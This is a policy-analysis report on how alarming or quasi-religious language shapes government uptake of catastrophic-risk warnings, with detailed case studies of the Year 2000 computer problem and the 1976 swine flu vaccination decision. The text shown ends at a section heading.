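# How extreme or quasi-religious framing affects policymakers' response to risk warnings

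## What makes a warning extreme, and what counts as uptake

Governments regularly receive warnings of events that could kill millions of people or disable the systems a country depends on. Scientists, doctors, engineers and intelligence analysts give the warnings, and ministers, legislators and civil servants decide whether and how to act on them. Arguments about such warnings tend to become arguments about language. Critics complained of scaremongering over the Year 2000 computer problem, swine flu and climate tipping points, and since 2023 they have said the same about artificial intelligence. These complaints raise the practical question of whether alarming language makes officials more or less likely to act.

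In this report, extreme framing means presenting a risk mainly through its worst outcome, such as collapse or extinction. Quasi-religious framing means presenting a warning in the language of prophecy, judgement or salvation. It also includes opponents describing a warning in those terms to discredit it.

A risk can be unlikely and still deserve money. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a tenth of humanity works out, on average, at more than eight million deaths. Yet even a plain description of that risk sounds unhinged, which makes it difficult to warn about. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, and reserve "existential" for cases from which humanity would not recover.

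Some people who work on policy expect talk of catastrophic risk to put officials off. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed sixteen people who deal with policy on AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, that officials who manage risk would find it "too far out", and that "tail end risk mitigation" might go down better. Another hoped that in three to five years people could tell a four-star general about work on existential risk and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this reaction is, and both speakers were describing how they expected others to react.

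### Size, nearness and tone

People who call a warning extreme may be objecting to the claimed size, certainty or nearness of the harm, or to a moral or prophetic tone. A warning can have one of these features without the others. An astronomer who gives a one-in-a-million chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact is warning of enormous harm but not claiming that it is likely. An engineer who says that a particular bridge will certainly fail this winter is describing a far smaller harm as certain and near.

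A warning can also come to seem more imminent after the expert has given it. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require annual emissions in 2030 to be 45 per cent below their 2010 level. Wight, a researcher at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes how this became headlines that the world had twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. The number of years was correct, but many readers came to see the deadline for a policy target as the date of a disaster.

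The distinction between size and likelihood also matters when judging a warning afterwards. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, treats mistakes about probability and severity as separate, since a forecaster can make either without the other. His example is the World Health Organization in 2009, which judged the spread of swine flu accurately but was slow to recognise and say how mild the virus was.

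Tone is harder to define. In *Warm Words*, Ereaut and Segnit (2006) studied the language used about climate change in about 600 British press articles, as well as advertisements, news clips and websites. They labelled the most common tone alarmist and heard in it a "quasi-religious register of death and doom". The same passages also used the imagery of disaster films and a vocabulary of acceleration and irreversibility, so in practice all the features occurred together. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) trace part of the pattern to the ancient story of the flood, in which human failings cause a single disaster and one person is warned in advance. They find echoes of the story in modern discussion of AI and climate change, but add that the resemblance does not make the modern ideas wrong.

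Whether the tone of a warning leaves the audience anything to do bears directly on policy. *Industrial Apocalyptic* (Peeples, Bsumek and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier work on rhetoric that distinguishes "tragic" stories of the end, in which the outcome is already fated, from "comic" ones, in which mistaken people can still change course. Only the comic version gives a finance ministry a reason to fund a response.

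Strong words may still be appropriate in a warning. In *The new climate discourse*, Risbey (2008) reviewed the evidence for applying terms such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" to climate change, asking whether such language was alarmist or accurate. It is right to check the evidence before judging the language, because a frightening word that the evidence supports may be bad tactics but is not an exaggeration.

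### Who supplies the language

Officials rarely hear a warning only in the expert's own words. They also read newspapers and hear from campaigners and from people who want the warning dismissed. The apocalyptic language can come from any of these sources.

An analysis of fifteen years of articles, reported in *The double-edged sword of catastrophe climate reporting* (Bindman, 2021), found that British newspapers began using phrases such as climate "crisis", "breakdown" and "catastrophe" far more often from the end of 2019. Ereaut and Segnit found alarmist language in environmental groups' material and government campaign literature as well as in tabloids. A minister irritated by such language may therefore be reacting to a newspaper headline or another department's leaflet rather than to anything a scientist wrote.

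Opponents of a warning sometimes introduce religious language themselves. Daily Maverick (2020) reported that President Trump told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2020 that climate "alarmists" were "prophets of doom". Nerlich (2013) attributes the label "alarmism" more to politics than to any change in what scientists were saying. It seems to have appeared as soon as climate science became climate politics, which scholars usually place in 1988.

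The label can also benefit the people who apply it. Peeples and colleagues argue that when news media call environmentalists apocalyptic, they make industry look moderate and draw attention away from industry's own predictions of ruin. One television advertisement from an American coal campaign used extreme framing itself, warning that environmental regulation would put tens of thousands of people out of work and could triple electricity rates.

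### Acknowledgement, commitment, follow-through

Uptake is what officials do with a warning. It has three steps, and a warning can stall after any of them.

Acknowledgement means that officials state in a speech, report or risk register that the risk is real. Most governments acknowledged climate change long ago. Nathan and Hyams note that the puzzle is now why senior decision-makers who accept the science do not act decisively, rather than how to persuade them to accept it.

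Commitment means that officials devote money, staff, an institution or a law to the risk. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is an example. According to Sundaram and Mani, it requires national disaster planning to assess and account for global catastrophic risks, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies.

Follow-through means that officials carry out the commitment and that it outlasts the first wave of attention. The International Health Regulations, the treaty-like rules under which states report dangerous outbreaks, have lasted. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees attributed the existence of such rules to ordinary bureaucratic habit, saying that people work on what is in front of them and that an initiative with resources gains momentum. By contrast, an epidemiologist in the same study said that public health agencies in Britain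 and the United States struggled to secure steady funding from year to year.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto divide the process similarly, asking when warnings of violent conflict persuade foreign policy-makers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilise. Follow-through adds the question of how much of this remains some years later, after press coverage has faded. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, observes that many outside advisers are satisfied once officials have heard and understood them, which is only acknowledgement.

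The three steps measure how far a government takes up a warning, not whether it should have. The 2003 invasion of Iraq scores well on all three because leaders declared a threat from weapons of mass destruction, committed vast resources to removing it and kept at it for years. Yet Meyer classes the invasion as an over-reaction, in both the scale of the response and its side effects.

### Two rival expectations

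Securitisation is the best-known theory of what happens when somebody declares an existential threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School, set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The theory starts from the idea that some utterances are also acts. To say "I promise" is to make a promise, and on this view to call something a matter of survival is to begin treating it as one. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of a migrant camp in Calais. Calling it "the Jungle" portrays the place as lawless and dangerous, which prepares people for a certain kind of response. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue is no longer handled through ordinary politics. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), acceptance serves to "legitimate the use of emergency measures".

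Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reconstructs the theory's three-stage sequence from some not entirely consistent passages in the book. First, an actor makes a securitising move by naming an existential threat to something valued. Securitisation exists once a relevant audience accepts that the threat is real. It "succeeds", in the school's sense, only when extraordinary measures follow, whether or not they avert the danger. The second stage corresponds roughly to acknowledgement and the third to commitment, while follow-through has no counterpart in the theory.

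Floyd suggests that in a liberal democracy, an extraordinary measure can be a new law made for the crisis, a grant of emergency powers, or the use of existing security forces or emergency law on a problem they have not handled before. This leaves out much sensible preparation, such as routine inspections under existing law. Some scholars therefore describe a separate logic of "riskification", in which governments respond to possible harms with permanent programmes to reduce vulnerability. Floyd rejects this distinction because it lets academics overrule what practitioners think they are doing. Her own test drops the requirements for an audience and an existential threat. It is met when somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under the actor's instruction then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat.

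Her version shows that the theory doesn't fully fit the usual situation of an expert. A president who declares an existential threat can instruct people to act on it, but a virologist can't. Somebody with power has to take up and repeat an outsider's alarming words before they can make exceptional measures possible.

According to the credibility account, an extreme claim makes officials trust the speaker less because they are already suspicious of warnings. Meyer writes that officials receive many warnings, which usually come with a request for public money. They are trained to look for the interest behind a claim, and they tend to see warnings as biased or manipulative. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that recipients may see a warning as a way of shifting blame, because it passes some responsibility to them. Meyer found that the people whose warnings worked tended to have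 personal contact with decision-makers, a good track record and a broadly shared political outlook. They also understood what the decision-makers cared about and were willing to take professional risks.

Because of that last quality, the credibility account is not simply an argument for calm. Meyer complains that warnings are too often vague or hedged, and he quotes a British scientist, Jonathan Ball, wondering whether some experts should have gone on the BBC early in 2020 to say that people "ought to be petrified". McQueen (2018), in *The Wages of Fear?*, goes further and defends fear as a rational and motivating response to climate change. But unlike a vision of the end, a blunt estimate of deaths with a probability and a date gives an official something to check.

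The two expectations predict different responses from officials. If securitisation is occurring, officials should adopt the existential language themselves, gain new powers or money, and defend the measures by citing the threat. If extreme claims have damaged credibility, the warning should fail at acknowledgement or soon after, and officials should talk more about the speaker than the evidence. Both could happen in one episode, with different audiences. A successful securitising move also has dangers. McQueen's research, as summarised by Stanford News (2017), suggests that people who see themselves in a struggle of good against evil become more willing to justify terrible means.

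### When the disaster does not arrive

A warning that seems not to have come true can also reduce trust in later ones, which is called the false-alarm effect. How large that loss of trust usually is remains a question for experiments. The earlier warning may only seem to have been wrong. An expert who gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster in a given year should expect no disaster nineteen times out of twenty, so a quiet year does not refute the estimate.

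Sometimes people prevent the harm they were warned about. This can lead to the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original warning look exaggerated. The harm stays small, so observers conclude that the danger was small and the money was wasted. But someone whose warning was simply wrong can also claim that the harm was prevented, and the two cases can look identical from outside. Telling them apart takes independent evidence, such as what happened in places that faced the same hazard and prepared less.

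Past outcomes can make officials more or less receptive to warnings. Meyer argues that a visible failure can promote "doomsayers" whom everyone had ignored, though they may just be gloomier and no better at forecasting, while success leads to complacency. For example, after investigators fairly quickly caught the perpetrators of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, many experts had the impression that jihadist terrorism was a nuisance under control.

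### Why the effect of language is hard to isolate

In real episodes, framing isn't random, because experts choose their words knowing the evidence and who has been listening. If they save their starkest language for the best-supported dangers, such language will tend to come before action even when officials respond only to the evidence. If experts turn to it after years of neglect, it will accompany inaction that it did not cause.

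The difficulty of acting also varies. Officials can accept a frightening warning easily when the remedy is a software repair, but much less easily when the remedy threatens a large industry. Party politics affects both the response to a warning and the way it is described, as the Davos speech shows. According to Meyer, the new US administration did not welcome warnings about al-Qaeda before September 2001 because they distracted from its foreign policy agenda; softer or harder wording would have met the same obstacle. News coverage is a further complication because heavy attention to a risk can both multiply alarming phrases and push governments to do too much.

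Authorities sometimes respond drastically without being prompted by rhetoric. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed northern European airspace, flights fell by more than 80 per cent within three days, and the industry lost over $1.7 billion. Meyer traces the decision to long-standing guidance that aircraft should avoid ash at any concentration.

Hindsight distorts the record too. Writers on the Rwandan genocide have cited many early warnings, but Meyer reports that many of these were vague or not credible. Checking the order of events helps with some of these problems, because language that appeared after a budget decision cannot have caused it. Comparing governments that heard the same warning and acted differently also helps. Officials' own explanations are weaker evidence. Meyer advises a healthy scepticism towards leaders' reasons for not believing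 a warning, and an official who blames the messenger's tone has an obvious interest in doing so.

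## The Year 2000 computer problem

Many computer programs written from the 1960s onwards stored the year as two digits, so 1966 became 66. Storage was expensive, and few programmers expected their work to still be running in 2000. A payroll program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year correctly calculates the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 95 = −95, and if it ignores the minus sign, it treats a five-year-old as 95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made a mistake of this kind in January 2000 and denied some employees a subsidy for families with children. Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the Year 2000 (Y2K) problem in the 1990s, includes the case in a long list of failures in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

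A single error, such as a wrongly refused subsidy, is easy to correct, but engineers worried that many systems might fail on the same night because they shared the same fault. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts stopped working. The repair itself was simple. Programmers could store all four digits of the year, or keep two and have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as a year in the 1900s. It was harder to find every date in old and often undocumented code, and then to change connected systems consistently.

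### From "Doomsday 2000" to government action

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, noticed the fault in 1978 while working for IBM. His boss told him to relax, because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. De Jager's *Doomsday 2000*, published in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in 1993, opens with a driver who can see that he is about to crash, and calls what the industry had delivered "a catastrophe". But the harms he names in that opening, a repair bill of billions of dollars and a loss of credibility for the industry, are less extreme than the title suggests. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, he said the magazine had chosen the title. He also recalled that people laughed at him at first, then called him a fear monger once they realised the danger was real. He said he only wanted people to test their systems.

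Senior managers and governments took several years to respond. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations in which 70 per cent of IT managers, but only 15 per cent of senior managers, were fully aware of the problem. Britain set up Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to alert private firms. The Labour government elected in 1997 added a better-funded agency, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million, and in 1998 set aside another £70 million to help smaller businesses. By then most audit firms had written to warn their clients that they might be unable to approve the accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working.

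In February 1998, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, an experienced government administrator, in charge. On 2 April the Senate set up its Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, with no senator objecting. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds for federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*.

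Banks and telephone companies soon told Koskinen that their lawyers would not let them share information with competitors, because doing so might break antitrust law and a firm that passed on mistaken information might be sued. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalls that there was no time for the usual hearings, so a bill had to pass both houses without objection. When the House clerk asked whether anyone objected, "no one said a word". The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act became law in October 1998 and limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith.

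Some legislators used frightening language themselves. Retro Report's documentary *Y2K* includes a clip from June 1998 in which Senator Christopher Dodd, the committee's vice-chairman, says that you wouldn't want to be in an aeroplane, a lift or a hospital. *Communications of the ACM* reported that Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, asked the same month what plans the Pentagon had if a breakdown of services called for martial law. But the council and the committee already existed by then, so these remarks cannot explain their creation.

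The committee was calmer in its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). It dismissed talk of the death of civilisation and said that planes would not fall out of the sky. It also concluded that the problem was "very real", that most affected industries had started too late, and that nobody had the data to predict what would happen on 1 January.

### North, Falwell and the survivalists

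By then Gary North was spreading a very different warning. He was a leading figure in Christian Reconstructionism, a movement that wants biblical law to govern society. In April 1999 he wrote that "it's impossible for everyone to get through Y2K alive" (Religion Watch, 1999). He had moved to Arkansas, where he had his own natural gas well. An obituary in Christianity Today (2022) describes him announcing the collapse of civilisation "eagerly—even gleefully" and coaching Christians to stockpile food, gold and guns. Yet North did not think the biblical end times had arrived. The Christian Research Institute's *High-Tech Apocalypse?* notes that he strongly criticised people who did, and that he was hopeful about the long run.

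In a sermon in August 1998, the television preacher Jerry Falwell suggested that God might be preparing to "jam our communications" and punish the nation's sins, and his church sold a three-part video for $28. But in a newsletter quoted in Baptist Press' *Y2K discussion heating up as countdown to 2000 begins*, he expected only "minimal Y2K problems". He told Christianity Today, for a January 1999 article, that he would prepare as he would for a natural disaster, with water, canned goods and perhaps a generator. North predicted far more deaths but relied less on prophecy.

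Listeners did not always distinguish the engineers' warnings from the preachers'. Christianity Today interviewed Thomas L. Clark, a Chicago man who sold food mills and planned to be in the wilderness by New Year. He said de Jager's articles and North's website had together convinced him that nobody would fix the problem in time. When a newspaper asked to photograph de Jager's survival supplies in 1999, he had none and offered his ordinary kitchen cupboards instead, and the paper lost interest.

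Many Christian leaders rejected the alarm. The Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, told members not to hoard food or withdraw their savings. Religion News Service's *Christian conservatives reconsider Y2K disaster warnings* (1999) reported that by October 1999 several prominent alarmists were backing away from their warnings. Michael Hyatt, a bestselling Christian author on the subject, had written that it was "downright impossible" for Y2K to cause anything less than major disruption. He now called himself "a Y2K agnostic", though his website still sold a year's food for four people at $3,395.

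Another of these authors, Shaunti Feldhahn, claimed that she and others like her were largely responsible for the urgency in government and business. The dates do little to support her claim, since the British agencies, the auditors' letters, the president's council and the Senate committee all came before Falwell's sermon, and her book came out some months after the sermon.

The religious warnings may have had an indirect effect. John Quiggin writes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that few policymakers took North seriously, but that his existence was useful to people who wanted comprehensive repairs, because they could see themselves as "the sensible centre" and treat anyone who doubted the need for the spending as an extremist on the other side. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had been one of those doubters in 1999, and he quotes no official who reasoned this way. The Senate committee came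 close in its 1999 report, which it opened by complaining that the press either overemphasised a handful of survivalists or played the event down as a hoax to sell equipment. It placed its own view between the two.

### Koskinen's attempt to avoid a panic

Koskinen needed thousands of organisations to hurry without frightening their customers. He told Retro Report that he would have liked to declare a national emergency to get the attention of small and medium-sized companies, "but the minute you do that, you're going to panic the public". By the second half of 1999, one of his biggest worries was a run on banks, petrol or food, which could happen even if every computer worked.

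This atmosphere made it hard to give ordinary advice. Catherine Woteki, the Agriculture Department's undersecretary for food safety, complained in Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999) that when officials suggested keeping a few days' food at home, people took it as a recommendation to hoard.

Koskinen put pressure on managers. He advised governors, mayors and company presidents to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior meeting, even if they knew nothing about computers. He and the National Governors Association invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, on the theory that a state without one would quickly appoint one to avoid embarrassment.

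The public got quarterly progress reports starting in January 1999. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting its work was only 40 per cent complete would cause alarm. Koskinen argued that people would believe an unflattering figure, since a dishonest industry would say it had finished, and that they would then trust the same industry when it later reported success. He also went to 23 local meetings where utilities, banks and emergency managers answered questions about their own area.

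Koskinen answered the doomsday stories in testimony to the House in November 1999, published as *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*. He said nuclear weapons would not launch themselves, because a launch requires human intervention. He acknowledged a concern that Russian early-warning systems might malfunction, and described a joint centre in Colorado where the United States and Russia would share data. He reported that 99 per cent of the electricity supply was ready but added that some systems elsewhere would certainly fail. He advised people to keep at least three days' food and water, as they might for a storm. Survivalists also recommended storing food, but in quantities that made sense only if society was about to collapse.

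Koskinen took the worst case seriously. Quiggin quotes him saying shortly after the date change that if nobody had done any more work after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". He was describing what would have followed from inaction, whereas North was telling people that it was too late to prevent disaster.

British officials gave louder warnings, announcing in 1999 that the bug would affect every business in the country, and Koskinen feared that the alarm would spread to America. It is hard to tell how much his own approach achieved. Bottled-water sales jumped in December, and news reports described a rise in gun sales. But Religion News Service found former alarmists quoting government and industry assurances where they had once quoted the Bible. Richard Landes, who directed a centre for millennial studies at Boston University, attributed the change to "heavy pressure on everybody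 to back off".

### What it cost and what failed

The committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives a rough estimate of $100 billion for American spending, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Rough estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion. The committee attributes the $500 billion figure to a *Newsweek* journalist, and Thomas says the global estimates are not well supported by evidence.

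The committee counted hundreds of computer problems in the first weeks of 2000, most of which technicians fixed quickly, and found no serious disruption. Wind-shear detectors failed at six American airports, including Chicago O'Hare and Atlanta, and were working again in just over two hours. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and received little data from five satellites for several days afterwards. Thomas describes that failure as self-inflicted, the result of a faulty Y2K repair.

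The most troubling failure on his list was a software error at nine British hospitals. In January 2000, the software began miscalculating women's dates of birth, which distorted their screening results for Down's syndrome. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

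At the start, Koskinen told reporters that he had the greatest "bag holder" job in the world, because if all went well everyone would ask what the fuss had been about. By his account, they began asking on New Year's Day. This looks like the preparedness paradox, and there is some evidence from Y2K to test it.

### Was the money wasted?

Quiggin thinks most of the advance work on the Year 2000 problem was unnecessary. He accepts that a few critical systems, such as an aircraft's navigation, needed checking beforehand. For nearly everything else he favours "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only when they break. Organisations routinely deal with software errors this way, and he argues that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to choose it. Many organisations had to handle the 2000 financial year during 1999, and little went wrong. The consultants Gartner had predicted that 35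 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

That conclusion is hasty, because the low failure rate partly reflected repairs that organisations had been making for years by 1999. But the Senate committee's own evidence supports him on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 put their failure rate at 2 to 3 per cent, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent.

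Quiggin argues that so few people objected because of who would have taken the blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a great deal of blame if something failed, while one who recommended checking everything was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Waiting was even more dangerous because American juries are hard on organisations that ignore a known risk. Koskinen's meeting for state coordinators relied on much the same fear. In a later Crooked Timber post, *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006), Quiggin puts more weight on scaremongering by consultants, but in the 2005 article he holds that they mainly amplified an existing concern.

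Fear of blame was probably not the only reason for caution. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K programme quotes staff saying that "people couldn't quantify the risk". Tolerance of the risk fell, in some cases to zero. Managers might have been just as cautious if they had not feared a lawsuit.

Thomas responds by citing faults that engineers found before they could do harm. The Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. BP Exploration told its consultants that an error it found on its oil platforms was serious enough to justify the whole programme. Thomas made his living from this work, and Quiggin had made public predictions against it, but the result of the reactor test does not depend on either writer's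 opinion.

These examples show only that some repairs were worth making. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4 per cent of those, or roughly three, would have gone wrong in 2000. Kraft could not have known which three without testing, and a fault in any of them could have stopped a production line. Whether the other 829 tests were wasteful depends on what a stoppage would have cost, and nobody has published that calculation for the programme as a whole. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on Y2K preparations, offered Slate a guess that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent.

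Quiggin's best-known evidence is the comparison between countries. Italy's official Y2K body met for the first time in February 1999. Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany over the New Year, and neither suffered the breakdown it feared. Italy had not done nothing, however. Thomas reproduces an attempt by the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center to adjust spending in 1999 for the size of each country's networks:

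| Country | Estimated spending in 1999 | Per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

Italy seems to have spent about half as much per telephone line as the United States, though telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers. Italy also spent the money late, after early starters had paid to develop automatic tools that cut the cost of fixing business software from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. By then, suppliers had also corrected products that they sold everywhere. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and benefit in the same way. Waiting might have made sense for one country, but if every country had waited, the cheap tools would not have existed.

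The comparison therefore suggests that a late and cheaper effort could succeed when others had started early, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had acted. The records of failures are also poor. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. It is also unclear whether heavy spending was limited to litigious English-speaking countries, as Quiggin's explanation requires, because some analysts cited by the committee thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

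Small businesses give Quiggin a stronger case, since they faced the same laws as larger firms and bought many of the same products. One survey in the committee's 1999 report found that more than 40 per cent of 14 million small American businesses planned to take no action. Few reported trouble afterwards. The president's council suggested that such firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly, which Quiggin reasonably takes as an admission that fixing systems after they failed had worked. However, a bank or an air traffic control centre is much less able to work by hand during a failure than a shop, which can write out receipts for a day.

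### Why the repairs were finished

Work on the Year 2000 problem had to be finished by 31 December 1999. Governments can usually postpone preparing for a disaster that has no date, and each delay looks harmless. With this fixed date, most companies set an internal deadline of December 1998 to leave a year for testing.

Managers could also test the warning themselves, after which they no longer had to decide whether de Jager was a crank. De Jager set his own computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and switched the computer off. When he restarted it, the year was set to 1984. When Chrysler tried the same thing at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out.

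The test also led to a repair that programmers already knew how to make. Suppliers and consultants earned large sums from the repair, and no major industry had to shrink. Phillimore and Davison (2002) observe in *A precautionary tale* that the corporations and governments that championed precaution over Y2K routinely opposed it over environmental problems such as global warming.

Fear of legal liability kept boards interested. Auditors could withhold approval of a company's accounts, and some estimates put the possible cost of litigation above $1 trillion. The same fear had made companies secretive, which is why the 1998 law mattered. Another act, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged parties to repair systems instead of going to court.

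Alarming language may have helped at the start. Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software vendor, told Columbia Engineering that organisations "needed panicking" because nobody did much until the last couple of years. Thomas also thinks some exaggeration was necessary to attract attention. However, both men worked in the business that benefited, and nearly two years after "Doomsday 2000" was published, the British survey found that most senior managers were still not fully aware of the problem.

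The Senate committee finished its work and closed on 29 February 2000. Some of the preparation proved useful later. Koskinen says American financial markets could reopen six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they had developed tests of their connections for Y2K. The warning itself gained a worse reputation, and in 2017 Thomas was still objecting to people who cited it as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

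## The swine flu warnings of 1976 and 2009

Unlike officials preparing for Y2K, who knew when the danger would arrive and could test for the fault beforehand, health officials who discover a new influenza virus cannot know when it will become a danger. They also have no laboratory test that can predict how many people it will kill. Manufacturers need months to make a vaccine, so governments must order it before they know whether anyone will need it. Governments accepted warnings under these conditions in 1976 and 2009, and critics later called both false alarms.

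### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta identified swine influenza in samples from him and three others.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, uses official files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. It gives four reasons why the finding worried CDC. The virus had apparently passed from person to person. Few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and experts believed that pandemics followed such changes. Experts also thought a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic,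 which killed some 20 million people, about 500,000 of them American.

The link with 1918 had a scientific basis. Richard Krause, who had just become director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, explains in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that survivors of 1918 had antibodies to the swine virus. This suggested that pigs had carried a descendant of the 1918 strain ever since. But shared ancestry did not show that the new virus was as deadly, and most of the infected soldiers had only a mild illness. By March investigators had counted thirteen sick men and one death, and had found no spread between people anywhere else. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus.

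CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but did not argue for these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgements rather than science. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make a vaccine.

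Reuel Stallones, a committee member and the dean of a school of public health, later described the reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four boxes. The boxes covered whether a pandemic came and whether the government ran a vaccination programme. People suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The table leaves out how likely each outcome was and any harm from the vaccine.

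### How "possible" became "will"

CDC's director, David Sencer, turned the committee's agreement into a nine-page memorandum. It listed among its "facts" that the new virus was related to the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which it said had killed 450,000 Americans. It called widespread swine flu in the coming winter "a strong possibility". Sencer recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population, at a total cost of $134 million, and vaccinate everyone within three months. He described the decision as "go or no go", to be made within about two weeks because manufacturers had to secure a new supply of the hens' eggs in which they grow the vaccine.

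On 15 March Sencer briefed David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, another official replied, "Unknown." That day Mathews wrote to the budget director that there were signs that the 1918 virus was returning, and that according to projections it "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

The experts' beliefs did not support that sentence. For 1918 to repeat itself, the virus had to spread widely and be as lethal as the 1918 strain. The chance of both is the chance of spread multiplied by the chance that a spreading virus would be that lethal. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some experts may have privately held the same figure for each. On that assumption, the lowest estimate gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one chance in 2,500, and the highest gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25. If a repeat of 1918 would kill a million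 Americans, the first figure implies 400 deaths on average and the second 40,000, excluding deaths from a milder pandemic. An official might reasonably choose different programmes for those two risks, but nobody gave Mathews or the president the numbers.

Officials had no estimate of the probability of a pandemic, so they relied on what they knew of the 1918 one. At Mathews's staff meeting that morning, the discussion turned into stories about it. Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new history of the 1918 pandemic and gave one to President Ford. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had grown up hearing his father's accounts of 1918, and his support mattered because the White House trusted him more than it trusted Sencer.

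Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who helped to run the programme at CDC, give a different account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They say that the agency deliberately played down 1918 in favour of the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that a member of Mathews's staff raised the fear of another 1918 with the White House. The memorandum that Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce does not support this, since its second "fact" is the 1918 death toll. CDC had also mentioned 1918 to reporters in February, and the *New York Times* put the virus's possible return on its front page. Still, Sencer never wrote that the new virus would be as severe as the 1918 one, a claim that Mathews added.

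Officials would probably have acted even without the comparison. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only 2 or 5 per cent. One of Ford's aides expected the memorandum to leak if the president turned it down, and called it "a gun to our head". Like the managers who paid for Y2K repairs, they expected more blame for a disaster than for unnecessary work. Several also had their own reasons to like the plan. Cooper had long wanted to raise public interest in immunisation, and Stallones saw a chance to show what epidemiology could do.

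The comparison with 1918 seems to have mattered more to the size of the programme. Sencer's memorandum included a cheaper option, under which the government would buy part of the vaccine and most people would get their injections through the usual channels. He warned that this would probably reach only half the population. That would be a respectable result against ordinary flu, but it was hard to defend to people who were thinking about the deaths of 1918.

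### A decision with no review point

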